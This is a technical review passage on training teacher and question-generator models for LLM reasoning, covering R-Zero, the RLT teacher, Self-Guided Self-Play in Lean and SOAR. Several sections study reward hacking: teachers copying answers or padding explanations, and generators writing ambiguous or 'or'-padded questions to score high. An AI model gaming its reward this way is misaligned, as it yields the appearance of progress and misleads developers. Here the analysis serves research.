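Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Question Begets Question*. Their student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, initially solved 5.6% of the problems in the 2025 and 2026 AIME. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5-mini wrote variants of problems that the student had solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. For example, a variant of a question about how many zeros 100! ends in might ask for the number in base 12. The solver then has to compare factors of 3 with pairs of factors of 2 to get 48, instead of counting factors of 5 to get 24. The researchers kept 300 variants per round, preferring those the student solved about half the time, and trained the student on them with GRPO.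 GPT-5-mini supplied final answers for this stage but no worked solutions.

They then shuffled all 6,000 problems and trained another copy of the starting model on them for the same 3,000 updates. It scored 14.4%, against 16.5% for the student that received the problems in their original order. In that order, each batch suited the student as it was in that round, rather than following an absolute scale from easy to hard. Shuffling probably gave the student many problems too early, when all its attempts would fail, or too late, when all would succeed.

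The difference is about 1.2 problems out of the 60 in the test. The three scores behind each average come from testing one trained model three times, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. The ordered run was slightly behind the shuffled one after 2,400 updates and gained its whole lead in the last 600.

The choice of seed problems made a bigger difference. Bao and colleagues repeated the loop with problems the student had solved in only 1 to 7 of 16 attempts, and the final score was 11.4%. A mixture of both kinds gave 11.9%. Neither was much better than the 11.5% from training on the original AIME problems alone.

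Kessler and colleagues found that difficult seeds work best, but they used supervised fine-tuning, where the student sees a worked answer even to a question it cannot solve. In reinforcement learning without worked answers, the student has to succeed sometimes. So it makes sense to choose questions the student fails for fine-tuning and questions it can nearly solve for reinforcement learning.

### A teacher trained to explain known answers

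Problems that the student never solves need an explanation from elsewhere, usually from a model strong enough to solve them. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), at Sakana AI, removed the need for such a strong model in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher (RLT) receives both the question and its solution, and only has to write the reasoning that connects them. This is much easier than solving the problem, so a small model can explain problems it could not solve itself.

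For each problem the teacher writes 64 explanations. A program places each one between the question and the solution, in the format of a student's own reasoning, and feeds the whole text to a student model. The student writes nothing. The program only reads off the probabilities that the student gives to each token, and computes the reward from them:

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

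$$r^{\text{SS}} = \text{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}$$

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \text{avg}\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_s(t \mid q))\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(t \mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_s(t \mid q))\}$$

Here q is the question, s the solution, t the explanation, π_θ the teacher and π_s the student. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

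The solution term, r^SS, is high when the student assigns a high probability to the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. It is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens plus a small contribution from the least likely token.

The plausibility penalty, r^KL, compares the teacher's and student's probabilities at each token of the explanation. The student's probabilities are conditioned only on the question and the explanation so far, while the teacher's are also conditioned on the solution. The penalty is large where the teacher writes something that makes sense only to a reader who already knows the answer.

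GRPO then compares the 64 rewards for each problem. Because the rewards are graded rather than 0 or 1, some explanations always score better than others, so the teacher can learn even from problems far beyond its ability.

### What happens when the teacher copies the answer

One of the paper's example questions asks for the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4 when x is zero or more. The solution is [4, ∞). A teacher could simply write "The range is [4, ∞)" as its explanation. The student would then assign the solution a probability close to 1, because language models readily repeat text in their input. The solution term would rise close to its maximum of zero.

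The plausibility penalty rises too. Suppose the student, given only the question, assigns the token "4" a probability of 2% at that point, while the teacher, given the solution, assigns it nearly 100%. The divergence at that token is about −ln 0.02, or 3.9. A proper explanation would first rewrite the expression as (x² + 2)², then state that it grows with x and equals 4 at x = 0. By the time the 4 appears, the student assigns it a high probability, so the divergence is small.

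Made-up averages show how the terms combine, leaving out the small α contributions. Suppose the copied answer gets −0.01 for the solution term and 0.8 for the penalty, so its reward is −0.01 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.41. The proper explanation gets a slightly lower solution term, −0.11, but a penalty of only 0.1, so its reward is much higher, at −0.11 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.41.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher without the plausibility penalty. It learned to copy the solution text, including headings and code, into the explanation. Students fine-tuned on its output averaged 34.1 across three benchmarks, compared with 39.2 for the same model before any fine-tuning. They had practised writing down a finished solution instead of working towards one, which does not help them solve new problems.

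Another teacher was trained with the penalty but without the α terms, which track the single worst token. Its explanations grew to nearly twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's. On a simple problem about how many sheets are needed to print N pages double-sided, it repeatedly checked the same formula for N = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Easy filler lowers an average, so one implausible step adds less to the penalty in a long explanation than in a short one. The teacher's students scored only modestly lower, averaging 47.4 compared with 49.5 under the full reward.

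### Results against text from much larger models

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained for 125 steps. It then explained just under 17,000 maths and coding problems, and Cetin and colleagues fine-tuned students of 7 and 32 billion parameters on these explanations. For comparison, they used an existing dataset in which DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had solved the same problems and another model had tidied the text. They used the same fine-tuning settings for both datasets.

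| Student and source of explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no fine-tuning | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7B, DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7B, RLT | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 32B, no fine-tuning | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32B, RLT | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The leads over R1 are small in absolute terms. The three benchmarks have 30, 500 and 198 questions, and each student answered each question once. The 32B student trained on RLT text got six more questions right than the one trained on R1 text, and the 7B student got about 14 more. The gaps were wider with 1,000 training problems, where the 7B student scored 47.4 against 42.4 and the 32B student scored 71.4 against 65.6. There is good evidence that a 7B teacher can match R1's text for this purpose, but weaker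 evidence that it does better when there is plenty of data.

For the 7B student, Sakana AI's announcement gives different figures, 26.3% against 18.9%. These appear to be improvements over the student before fine-tuning, not benchmark scores. The company also reports that training the 32B student took less than a day on one machine.

The small teacher still relied partly on a large model. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning, rearranged into the teaching format. The student that scored its explanations had also been trained on text from R1.

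In a separate experiment, the researchers took the teacher after that first fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, had it write 16 explanations for every problem, and ranked them by reward. Training a student on only the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement that R1's text gave. The teacher therefore had much of its ability to teach before reinforcement learning, and the reward was useful for selecting good explanations as well as for training the teacher.

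They also compared RLT with a 7B teacher trained, as is usual, to solve problems. After a further round of reinforcement learning, students first trained on RLT explanations averaged 50.5. Those first trained on the solver's text averaged 38.6, or 43.9 if GPT-4.1-mini had cleaned it up. The solver started from plain Qwen, without the R1 examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

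### Understanding an explanation and learning from it

The reward measures how well the student predicts the solution when given the explanation. The student's weights do not change during this test, and nobody checks what it can do afterwards without the explanation. Suppose an explanation states that the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15 is 84 by Heron's formula. The student can easily finish the problem from there, but fine-tuning on the explanation may not teach it to use the formula on another triangle.

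The ranking experiment suggests that explanations with a higher reward usually teach the student better. Cetin and colleagues trained a separate student on each of the 16 ranks of explanation, and the correlation between rank and final score was above 0.89. But the teacher that wrote all of those explanations had not yet been trained on the reward. A reward can rank ordinary explanations well and still fail once a teacher optimises it, as the solution term did when Cetin and colleagues used it alone.

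The scoring student also never changes, so the teacher cannot adjust as a real student improves. Cetin and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the need for known solutions.

Three papers from October 2026 address parts of this. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains the teacher to take over from a student's half-finished reasoning and reach the right answer, so its corrections fit the situations the student gets into. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), the student talks a problem through with a tutor, then solves a new problem with the tutor's messages hidden. This tests transfer more directly, although the student still sees its own side of the conversation. *Sherpa* (2026) scores a tutor by comparing the student's results with and without the tutoring dialogue in view, which again measures how much reading the dialogue helps.

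In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known solutions. They trained a model to write questions for on-policy distillation, where the teacher corrects the student's own text. A question earns a high reward if teacher and student disagree about the next token but the teacher's preferred tokens are still among the student's leading candidates. This happens, for example, when the student favours "plus" but also gives "minus" a fairly high probability, and the teacher strongly prefers "minus". The disagreement adds little to the reward if the teacher prefers a word to which the student gives almost no probability. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained with these questions averaged 46.2 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.0 with real questions and 41.1 with questions from the same question-writing model before its training. Sun and colleagues describe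 their reward as a surrogate for learning value, not a direct estimate of improvement.

The direct alternative is to train a student on each lesson and test it afterwards. The RLT teacher trained for 125 steps with 1,024 explanations per step, so this would have required 128,000 separate student training runs.

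## Rewarding a question generator for difficulty, and how the reward fails

Training and testing a separate student for every lesson usually takes too much compute, so developers often give the teacher a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the student's progress without measuring it. The most common proxy is difficulty. One copy of a model writes questions, another copy attempts them, and the first copy earns a reward for questions that the second solves only some of the time. This method, called self-play, comes from game programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves. The copy that writes questions is the question generator, which researchers also call a challenger, proposer or conjecturer, and the other copy is the solver.

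### Why a solve rate of one half

Under GRPO, the solver learns from the contrast between right and wrong attempts at the same question. If it makes G attempts and a share p of them are right, the number of pairs with one right and one wrong attempt is

$$pG \times (1-p)G = G^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is right with probability p, and it is largest at p = ½. With eight attempts, four right answers give 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, seven give 7, and eight give none. *TTSR* (2026) shows that a reward based on this variance also rises and falls with the reward differences that drive GRPO's update.

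A large update may not be useful. If the question were to predict a fair coin toss, the solver would be right half the time but would have nothing to learn.

### R-Zero's reward

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a self-play loop that starts from a single base model, with no questions or answers from people. To score a new question, the solver answers it ten times. Since nobody has supplied the right answer, a program treats the most common one as correct and computes p̂, the share of the ten answers that agree with it. The generator's reward is

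$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

This equals 1 when half the answers agree and falls in a straight line to 0 when all of them do. To discourage duplicates, the program also groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and subtracts each group's share of the batch. For a question in a group of size |C| and a batch of size B, the full reward is

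$$r = \max\left(0,\; r_{\text{uncertainty}} - \frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

After a few updates, the generator writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, using the majority answer as the correct one. The generator then trains against the improved solver, and the loop repeats.

Three iterations raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. The difficulty reward accounts for only part of gains like this. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, questions from an untrained generator raised the solver's score from 48.6 to 52.1, and training the generator added another 1.6 points.

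### An ambiguous question can earn the maximum

The reward measures how much the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. For example, the question "A bag holds 3 red and 5 blue balls. Sam draws two. What is the chance of one of each colour?" doesn't specify whether Sam puts the first ball back. The answer is 15/28 if Sam doesn't and 15/32 if Sam does. If the solver answers eight times and gives each answer four times, p̂ is 0.5 and the ambiguous question earns the maximum reward of 1.

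A sound question, by contrast, might be "What is the smallest positive integer with exactly ten divisors?" If seven of the eight answers are 48, which is right, then p̂ is 0.875 and the reward is only 0.25.

R-Zero's filter adds to the problem because it keeps questions with p̂ within 0.25 of one half, so the bag question enters the solver's training set and the divisor question does not. GRPO then pushes the solver towards one reading of the bag question and away from the other, though both are equally defensible. Huang and colleagues point out that the filter removes many badly posed questions, because these often produce very little agreement. This works for a question that draws ten different answers, but not for one with two natural readings.

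Ambiguity is probably the smaller part of the problem in practice. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran a version of R-Zero for five iterations and had GPT-4.1-mini check the final questions that passed the difficulty filter. It judged that about 90% were well posed but only about 30% came with a correct answer. In this version, the generator supplies the answers, so there is no vote. Most of the bad training signal therefore came from sound questions with wrong answers, unless GPT-4.1-mini missed many ambiguities or made many other mistakes.

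Majority votes also become less accurate. Treating GPT-4o's answers as correct, Huang and colleagues found that the majority was right on 79% of a sample of questions after the first iteration, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. This follows from the reward, because as the solver improves, the generator has to write harder questions to keep agreement near one half, and the majority is wrong more often on harder questions.

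*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several variants of the solver, since a single model can be consistently and confidently wrong. This could expose errors that only one variant makes. But the variants would probably disagree on the bag question too.

### Questions become longer and more alike

Once a type of question earns a high reward, training makes the generator more likely to write it again. R-Zero's repetition penalty does little to stop this. In a batch of 128, ten near-copies of a question each lose only 10/128, or about 0.08. A template that reliably earns 0.9 before the penalty still earns 0.82 after it, and an unfamiliar type of question will usually earn less until the generator learns to write it at the right difficulty. The generator's output therefore narrows to a few kinds of question, a failure called diversity collapse.

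Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, scored R-Zero's questions on the variety of their two-word sequences. The score fell from 35 to below 20 within the first 50 training steps. It then rose again, but only as the questions became much longer, and a longer text contains more different word pairs whatever it is about. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length and regard as reward hacking.

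The solver's scores eventually fall as well. Huang and colleagues saw the 4-billion-parameter model drop from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth iteration, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. In *R-Diverse* (2026), Li, He and colleagues continued R-Zero to a fifth iteration and measured 42.9, almost back to the score before training.

A developer watching the usual statistics may not notice in time that training has stopped improving the model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4, but the variance of the rewards, the randomness of the model's output and two measures of word variety gave no warning. They propose fitting a small language model to one round's questions and answers and measuring how much worse it predicts the next round's. This gap reached zero in round 3, one round before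 accuracy peaked. Stopping when the gap reaches zero is a plausible rule, though a round full of new kinds of error would also produce a gap.

### Variety that exists only on the surface

R-Zero compares the words of each question with others in the same batch, so it misses two kinds of repetition. The first is repeating questions from earlier iterations. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to any of its three closest matches among the earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even though the repetition penalty fell.

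The second is to ask for the same skill in different words. A farm with 35 heads and 94 legs has 23 chickens and 12 rabbits. A car park with 20 vehicles and 56 wheels has 8 cars and 12 motorcycles. The two problems share few words, but both are solved with the same pair of equations with different numbers.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, measured the narrowing by sorting the roughly 12,500 training problems of MATH, a set of human-written competition problems, into 128 clusters of similar text and assigning each generated question to the nearest cluster. The base model's questions covered 89 clusters before any self-play and 65 after R-Zero. After R-Zero, one cluster held 951 questions, nearly all about dividing polynomials.

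A typical question asks for the smallest n such that 1 + x + … + xⁿ is divisible by x² + x + 1. Others replace the divisor with x³ + x² + x + 1 or x⁴ + 1. The sum equals (xⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/(x − 1), so the solver only has to find when n + 1 is a multiple of 3, 4 or 8, which gives n = 2, 3 and 7 respectively. Another of Mishra's examples asks when xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. The roots of x² + x + 1 are cube roots of 1, and no power of a cube root of 1 equals −1, so the question has no answer, although the generator was trained to write questions at the edge of the solver's ability.

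Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the collapse happened between the first and second iterations, while measures of word overlap stayed flat. A developer who waits for visible repetition may therefore step in too late.

In these runs, the answers got worse as the questions lost variety, so it's unclear how much of the solver's decline comes from lost variety. To separate the two, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from an ordinary run and from a run that forced the generator to vary its wording. They kept only the questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter solver on each set. The solver trained on the varied questions scored 41.3 on average, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on the ordinary questions. Variety therefore seems to matter even when the answers are right.

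### A difficulty reward with a reliable checker

Lean is a programming language for formal mathematics. Its compiler checks every step of a proof, so self-play in Lean needs no majority vote. Lean statements are also unambiguous. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean to test whether the difficulty reward works when correctness is not in doubt. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level.

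Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives one model three roles. All three copies start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for Lean proofs. In each round, the generator sees every problem that the solver has not yet proved and writes one related theorem for each, which should be easier. The solver attempts every original problem and every new theorem eight times. The third copy, the guide, rates how relevant and how clear each new theorem is. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems it proves more than half the time, and the generator trains on the reward

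$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. The highest value, 0.875, therefore goes to a theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts. *Absolute Zero* (2025), an earlier system in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks, also rewards the hardest solvable problems. Rewarding rare successes suits the Lean solver because it trains only on correct proofs and learns most from those it seldom finds.

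The guide scores relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant assumptions as 0 or 1. These combine into

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\left(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\right)$$

If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. Suppose a theorem has relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, and the solver proves it once in eight attempts. Its guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and its reward is 0.875 × 7, or about 6.1. A theorem of the same difficulty whose conclusion joins several unrelated alternatives gets a reward of zero.

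Bailey and colleagues ran this for 200 rounds, much longer than earlier self-play experiments. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems proved at least once to estimate the share each method would approach with unlimited compute. The estimate for self-play was 7% higher than for the best of three plain reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the 3,323 problems alone. Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that plain reinforcement learning never proved, although it ran for about twice as long.

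The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had trained on the same problems for about 200 rounds.

### What happened without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and kept only R_solve, over 80% of the generated theorems eventually had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

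Adding "or" clauses can make a theorem harder to prove without making it false. For any even n, n² is divisible by 4, so it is also true that n² is divisible by 4, or n is prime, or n³ ends in 7. The extra clauses give the solver more to read and more wrong approaches to try, which lowers its solve rate and raises the generator's reward, but they contain no mathematics worth learning. For one of the original problems, about the sides of a triangle, the generator with the guide wrote a version late in training that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a step the full proof needs, while the generator without the guide wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

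The unguided generator produced more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, yet the solver proved fewer of the original problems. Counting usable training problems would therefore have wrongly favored the unguided generator.

However, the guide raised the fitted ceiling only modestly, from 65.5% to 67.1%, and refitting the curve on random halves of the data moved the ceiling by about 1.1 points. Making the generator work from unsolved problems had a larger effect. In a run without the unsolved problems or the guide, the generator wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than under plain reinforcement learning.

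Bailey and colleagues also tried freezing the generator, which rules out reward hacking because the generator never trains on the reward. The frozen version beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than both trained versions, even the one without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen generator could write, so fewer of its theorems were useful. A generator trained on a flawed reward can therefore still be better than one that never adapts.

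The difficulty reward also depends on how the solver trains. When Bailey and colleagues switched the solver to CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does, the solver's attempts at any one theorem became nearly identical. Most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, so the generator earned almost no reward and stopped learning. The solver's ceiling was essentially the same as with CISPO alone.

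### What each remedy brings in from outside

The remedies differ in how much they add to what the model already contains, and each leaves the generator something to exploit.

| Remedy | Outside information | What the generator could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples in the prompt (Yu and colleagues) | About 2,300 to 11,600 human questions | Ambiguous questions written in a human style |
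| Memory of past questions, compared by skill (Li and colleagues) | A coding model and a model that compares code | The same skill behind different-looking code |
| Reward for covering rare topics (Mishra) | A topic map built from 12,500 human problems | Flawed questions on rare topics |
| Random limits on vocabulary (Dineen and colleagues) | None | Wrong answers and ambiguity |
| Guide model (Bailey and colleagues) | A rubric that people refined by hand | Flaws missing from the rubric |
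| Starting from unsolved problems (Bailey and colleagues) | 3,323 target problems | Related theorems padded with needless clauses |

Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, keeps R-Zero's reward but adds up to five human questions to each generator prompt, drawn from a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions from the web. Question length and variety stayed stable throughout training. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average over nine benchmarks was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 with 1% of the human data and 56.7 with 5%. A model trained on all of WebInstruct scored 56.0. But the solver also trained directly on the human questions, so the gain doesn't come only from a better generator.

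In R-Diverse, Li and colleagues translate each question into a short program and penalise questions whose programs resemble earlier ones, including those from past iterations. The chicken and car-park problems become almost the same program, so the second gets a smaller reward. The 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score kept rising for five iterations, to 52.6. It was 49.6 without the memory of past iterations, and 50.5 when questions were not compared as programs. The method suits mathematics, but there is no obvious way to turn a question about history or style into a program.

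Mishra's system, Prism, multiplies the difficulty reward by a bonus for neglected topics. If the generator has visited topic c n_c times and n̄ is the average over all topics, the multiplier is

$$1 + 5\,e^{-n_c/\bar{n}}$$

Prism multiplies the reward by 6 for a question in an untouched topic, by 2.8 in an average one, and by about 1 in a heavily used one. It also moves the peak of the difficulty reward from 50% agreement to 75%. Before the topic bonus, the bag question would earn 0.38 and the divisor question 0.69, which reverses R-Zero's ranking. The bonus could restore R-Zero's ranking if ambiguous probability questions fell in an untouched topic. The bag question would then earn about 2.3, while the divisor question would stay at 0.69 if its topic were heavily used.

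Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 topics, but the solver's score on MATH-500 rose only from 79.6 to 81.0, or about seven more correct answers out of 500. With a larger bonus, the score fell to 78.8. The coverage figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because Mishra measured coverage with the same topic map that the reward used.

Dineen and colleagues' method, vocabulary dropout, bans a random 15% or 25% of tokens from the generator's output and changes the selection with every batch, so the generator can't rely on one template for long. After five iterations with 25% of tokens banned, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8, compared with 39.4 for ordinary R-Zero and 38.9 for the untrained model. Some of the gain may come from quantity, since the method also doubled the number of questions with correct answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, banning 25% of tokens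 lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, while banning 15% raised it to 39.3. The method adds no knowledge and doesn't verify answers, so it works best with a separate check on them.

The guide in Self-Guided Self-Play is a copy of the same model, but its instructions reflect a good deal of human judgement. Bailey and colleagues watched a long trial run, noted what was wrong with the generated theorems, and rewrote the instructions to penalize those flaws, which is why the rubric marks "or" clauses down heavily. A generator that padded its theorems in a different way might still pass. The guide also never trains, so its standard for a useful theorem stays fixed while the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains its judge along with the generator and solver, on pairs of responses produced inside the loop, because a fixed judge may limit how far the others can improve.

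Working from unsolved problems is the most promising of these remedies because it directs practice toward a goal, which rewarding difficulty alone cannot do. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the same objection to using R-Zero's reward to train models that use tools on images, because a question may confuse the solver without requiring a tool. Even in Self-Guided Self-Play, the generator earns its reward whether or not the solver proves the target problem. Bailey and colleagues suggest training the guide to give high scores to theorems that were quickly followed by a proof of their target, which would tie the reward to measured progress.

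## Rewarding the teacher for the student's measured improvement

A developer can train a student on the teacher's problems, test it on real ones, and reward the teacher by how much the student's score rose. This reward is grounded in measured improvement rather than in a stand-in such as difficulty. The teacher earns nothing for padded theorems or ambiguous questions unless training on them raises the student's score.

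### One training problem inside another

Two optimisations are nested here. The inner one is ordinary training, in which a set of problems X moves the student's weights from θ to θ′(X). The outer one adjusts the teacher's weights φ so that the trained student does well on real problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, write it as

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\pi^T_\phi}\left[R\left(\pi^S_{\theta'(X)},\, D\right)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta'(X)=\text{RL-update}(\theta, X)$$

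Here π^T is the teacher, π^S is the student, D is a collection of real problems, and R is the student's score on them. The expectation averages over the problem sets the teacher might write.

One way to improve φ is to differentiate the student's final score with respect to the training data. The result is a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's score with respect to some setting of its training. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the calculation has to run backwards through every update and needs all the intermediate states. For a student with 3 billion parameters, one copy of the weights takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Ten updates therefore need about 60 gigabytes for the weights alone, plus memory for the optimiser's records and the student's attempts at the problems. Text also can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts,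 as differentiation requires, because a 7 in a problem can be replaced with an 8 but not moved slightly towards it.

Reinforcement learning avoids all of this by treating the student's training as a black box that takes in problems and returns a number:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R(X)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi^T_\phi(X)\right]$$

The only derivative on the right is that of the teacher's probability of writing X. The program makes high-scoring sets more likely and low-scoring sets less likely, without determining why a set helped. This gives it far less information than a metagradient, which would show how every part of the data affected the result, because the black box returns only one number per training run.

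### One step of SOAR

Sundaram and colleagues built this loop and named it SOAR. The teacher and the student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The real problems are ones this model failed in all 128 attempts.

At each step the teacher writes 256 maths problems with answers, which the program divides into four sets of 64. The prompt, which never changes, lists seven topics, from prealgebra to precalculus, and asks for an original problem that takes at least two or three steps to solve. It includes none of the hard problems. It also has no sample problems, because the teacher often copied them in early trials. The program discards badly formatted outputs but doesn't check whether the answers are right.

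Four copies of the current student then train separately on each set. Each copy makes ten updates with eight problems per update and attempts every problem 32 times. It then answers 64 hard problems, drawn at random for that step, always choosing the most probable next token. The reward for set k is

$$R_k = \text{accuracy after training on set } k \;-\; \text{accuracy before}$$

averaged over the four copies. All 64 problems in the set receive this same reward, including any that contributed nothing.

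The teacher learns through RLOO, which calculates each set's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other three sets from its own reward. If the rewards are 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the advantages are +0.030, +0.003, −0.010 and −0.023, and the teacher becomes more likely to write problems like those in the first set. The program then throws away all 16 trained students and starts the next step from the same baseline student.

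If the baseline student never changed, the teacher would keep writing questions suited to a beginner. SOAR therefore tracks the average reward over the last three steps, and when it exceeds 0.01, one of the trained students becomes the new baseline. SOAR chooses the student with the median score among the four trained on the best of the four question sets, which guards against promoting a lucky run. It also saves that question set, and the saved sets are called promotion questions.

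In one run, the reward fluctuated until about step 18, then climbed until step 27 and triggered a promotion. The reward then dropped, because lessons that had helped the old baseline helped the new one less, and it climbed again from step 80 to step 86. No run had more than four promotions in its 200 steps.

### Separating improvement from luck

One extra correct answer out of 64 raises a student's accuracy by 0.016, which is more than the promotion threshold of 0.01. A single test of a single student is therefore almost useless. If a student has a 2% chance of solving each hard problem, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.0175 from luck alone.

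Averaging over four students cuts this to roughly 0.009, if their results are independent. That is still about as large as the differences the teacher has to learn from, so much of the ranking of the four sets in any one step is probably due to chance. The teacher can learn only because chance variation averages out over many steps while real differences add up.

Promotions are more reliable because the threshold applies to an average over 16 students and three steps, or 3,072 answers. To reach it, the students have to get about 31 more answers right than the baseline would. Assuming independence again, chance moves this average by only about 0.0025. The real figure is higher, since all 16 students in a step face the same 64 problems and share one measurement of the baseline. An error in the baseline measurement can affect a promotion but not the teacher's update, because it shifts all four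 rewards equally and cancels when RLOO compares them.

### What the students gained

Sundaram and colleagues took hard problems from three collections of competition maths, keeping only those the model failed in all 128 attempts. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, and they put half of each into a test set. They trained teachers on the MATH and HARP problems and used OlympiadBench to test whether the lessons transfer.

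The main measure is pass@32, the share of test problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. Every trained student in the table also practised on the hard training problems.

| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| + 128 problems from a difficulty-rewarded teacher | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
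| + 128 problems from the final SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 (MATH teacher), 11.1 (HARP teacher) |
| + promotion questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 (MATH teacher), 12.0 (HARP teacher) |
| + 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| + all 6,750 real MATH training problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

Promotion questions added 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (before rounding) compared with training on the hard problems alone. They also transferred to OlympiadBench, where questions from the MATH teachers added 3.7 points and those from the HARP teachers added 5.1. The full MATH training set, used to represent an ample supply of easier human-written problems, added 12.4 points on MATH, so the promotion questions recovered 75% of that gain. They recovered about 50% of the corresponding gain on HARP.

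The students remained weak in absolute terms. On MATH, they solved about 33 more of the 360 problems at least once in 32 attempts. With a single attempt, their score rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, or from about two problems to six.

The original model could score 7.5% on problems it had failed 128 times because failing 128 times doesn't mean that a problem is impossible. With a true solve rate of 0.25%, a model fails all 128 attempts 73% of the time and still has an 8% chance of at least one success in 32 new ones. Direct training stalls because, at that rate, 92% of groups of 32 attempts contain no success. SOAR helped a student get past this stall, which is a weaker result than teaching it to solve problems it could never have solved.

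The obvious alternative to training a teacher is to sample more from the student. When Sundaram and colleagues gave the student 128 attempts per hard problem instead of 32, pass@32 on MATH rose by only 2.8 points, and results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.4). This is good evidence that four times the sampling isn't enough, but the two methods didn't use equal compute. An ordinary student run took about 96 GPU-hours, so the larger one probably took under 400, while training a SOAR teacher took more than 1,500.

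### Teaching without being able to solve

After training, the SOAR teacher was no better at solving the hard problems than the original model, although its lessons had helped students solve more of them. The original model could already write useful problems. Some students trained on its problems did as well as those trained on the SOAR teacher's, but their results varied much more from run to run, at least on MATH. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the ability to teach was latent in the model and that the reward made it reliable.

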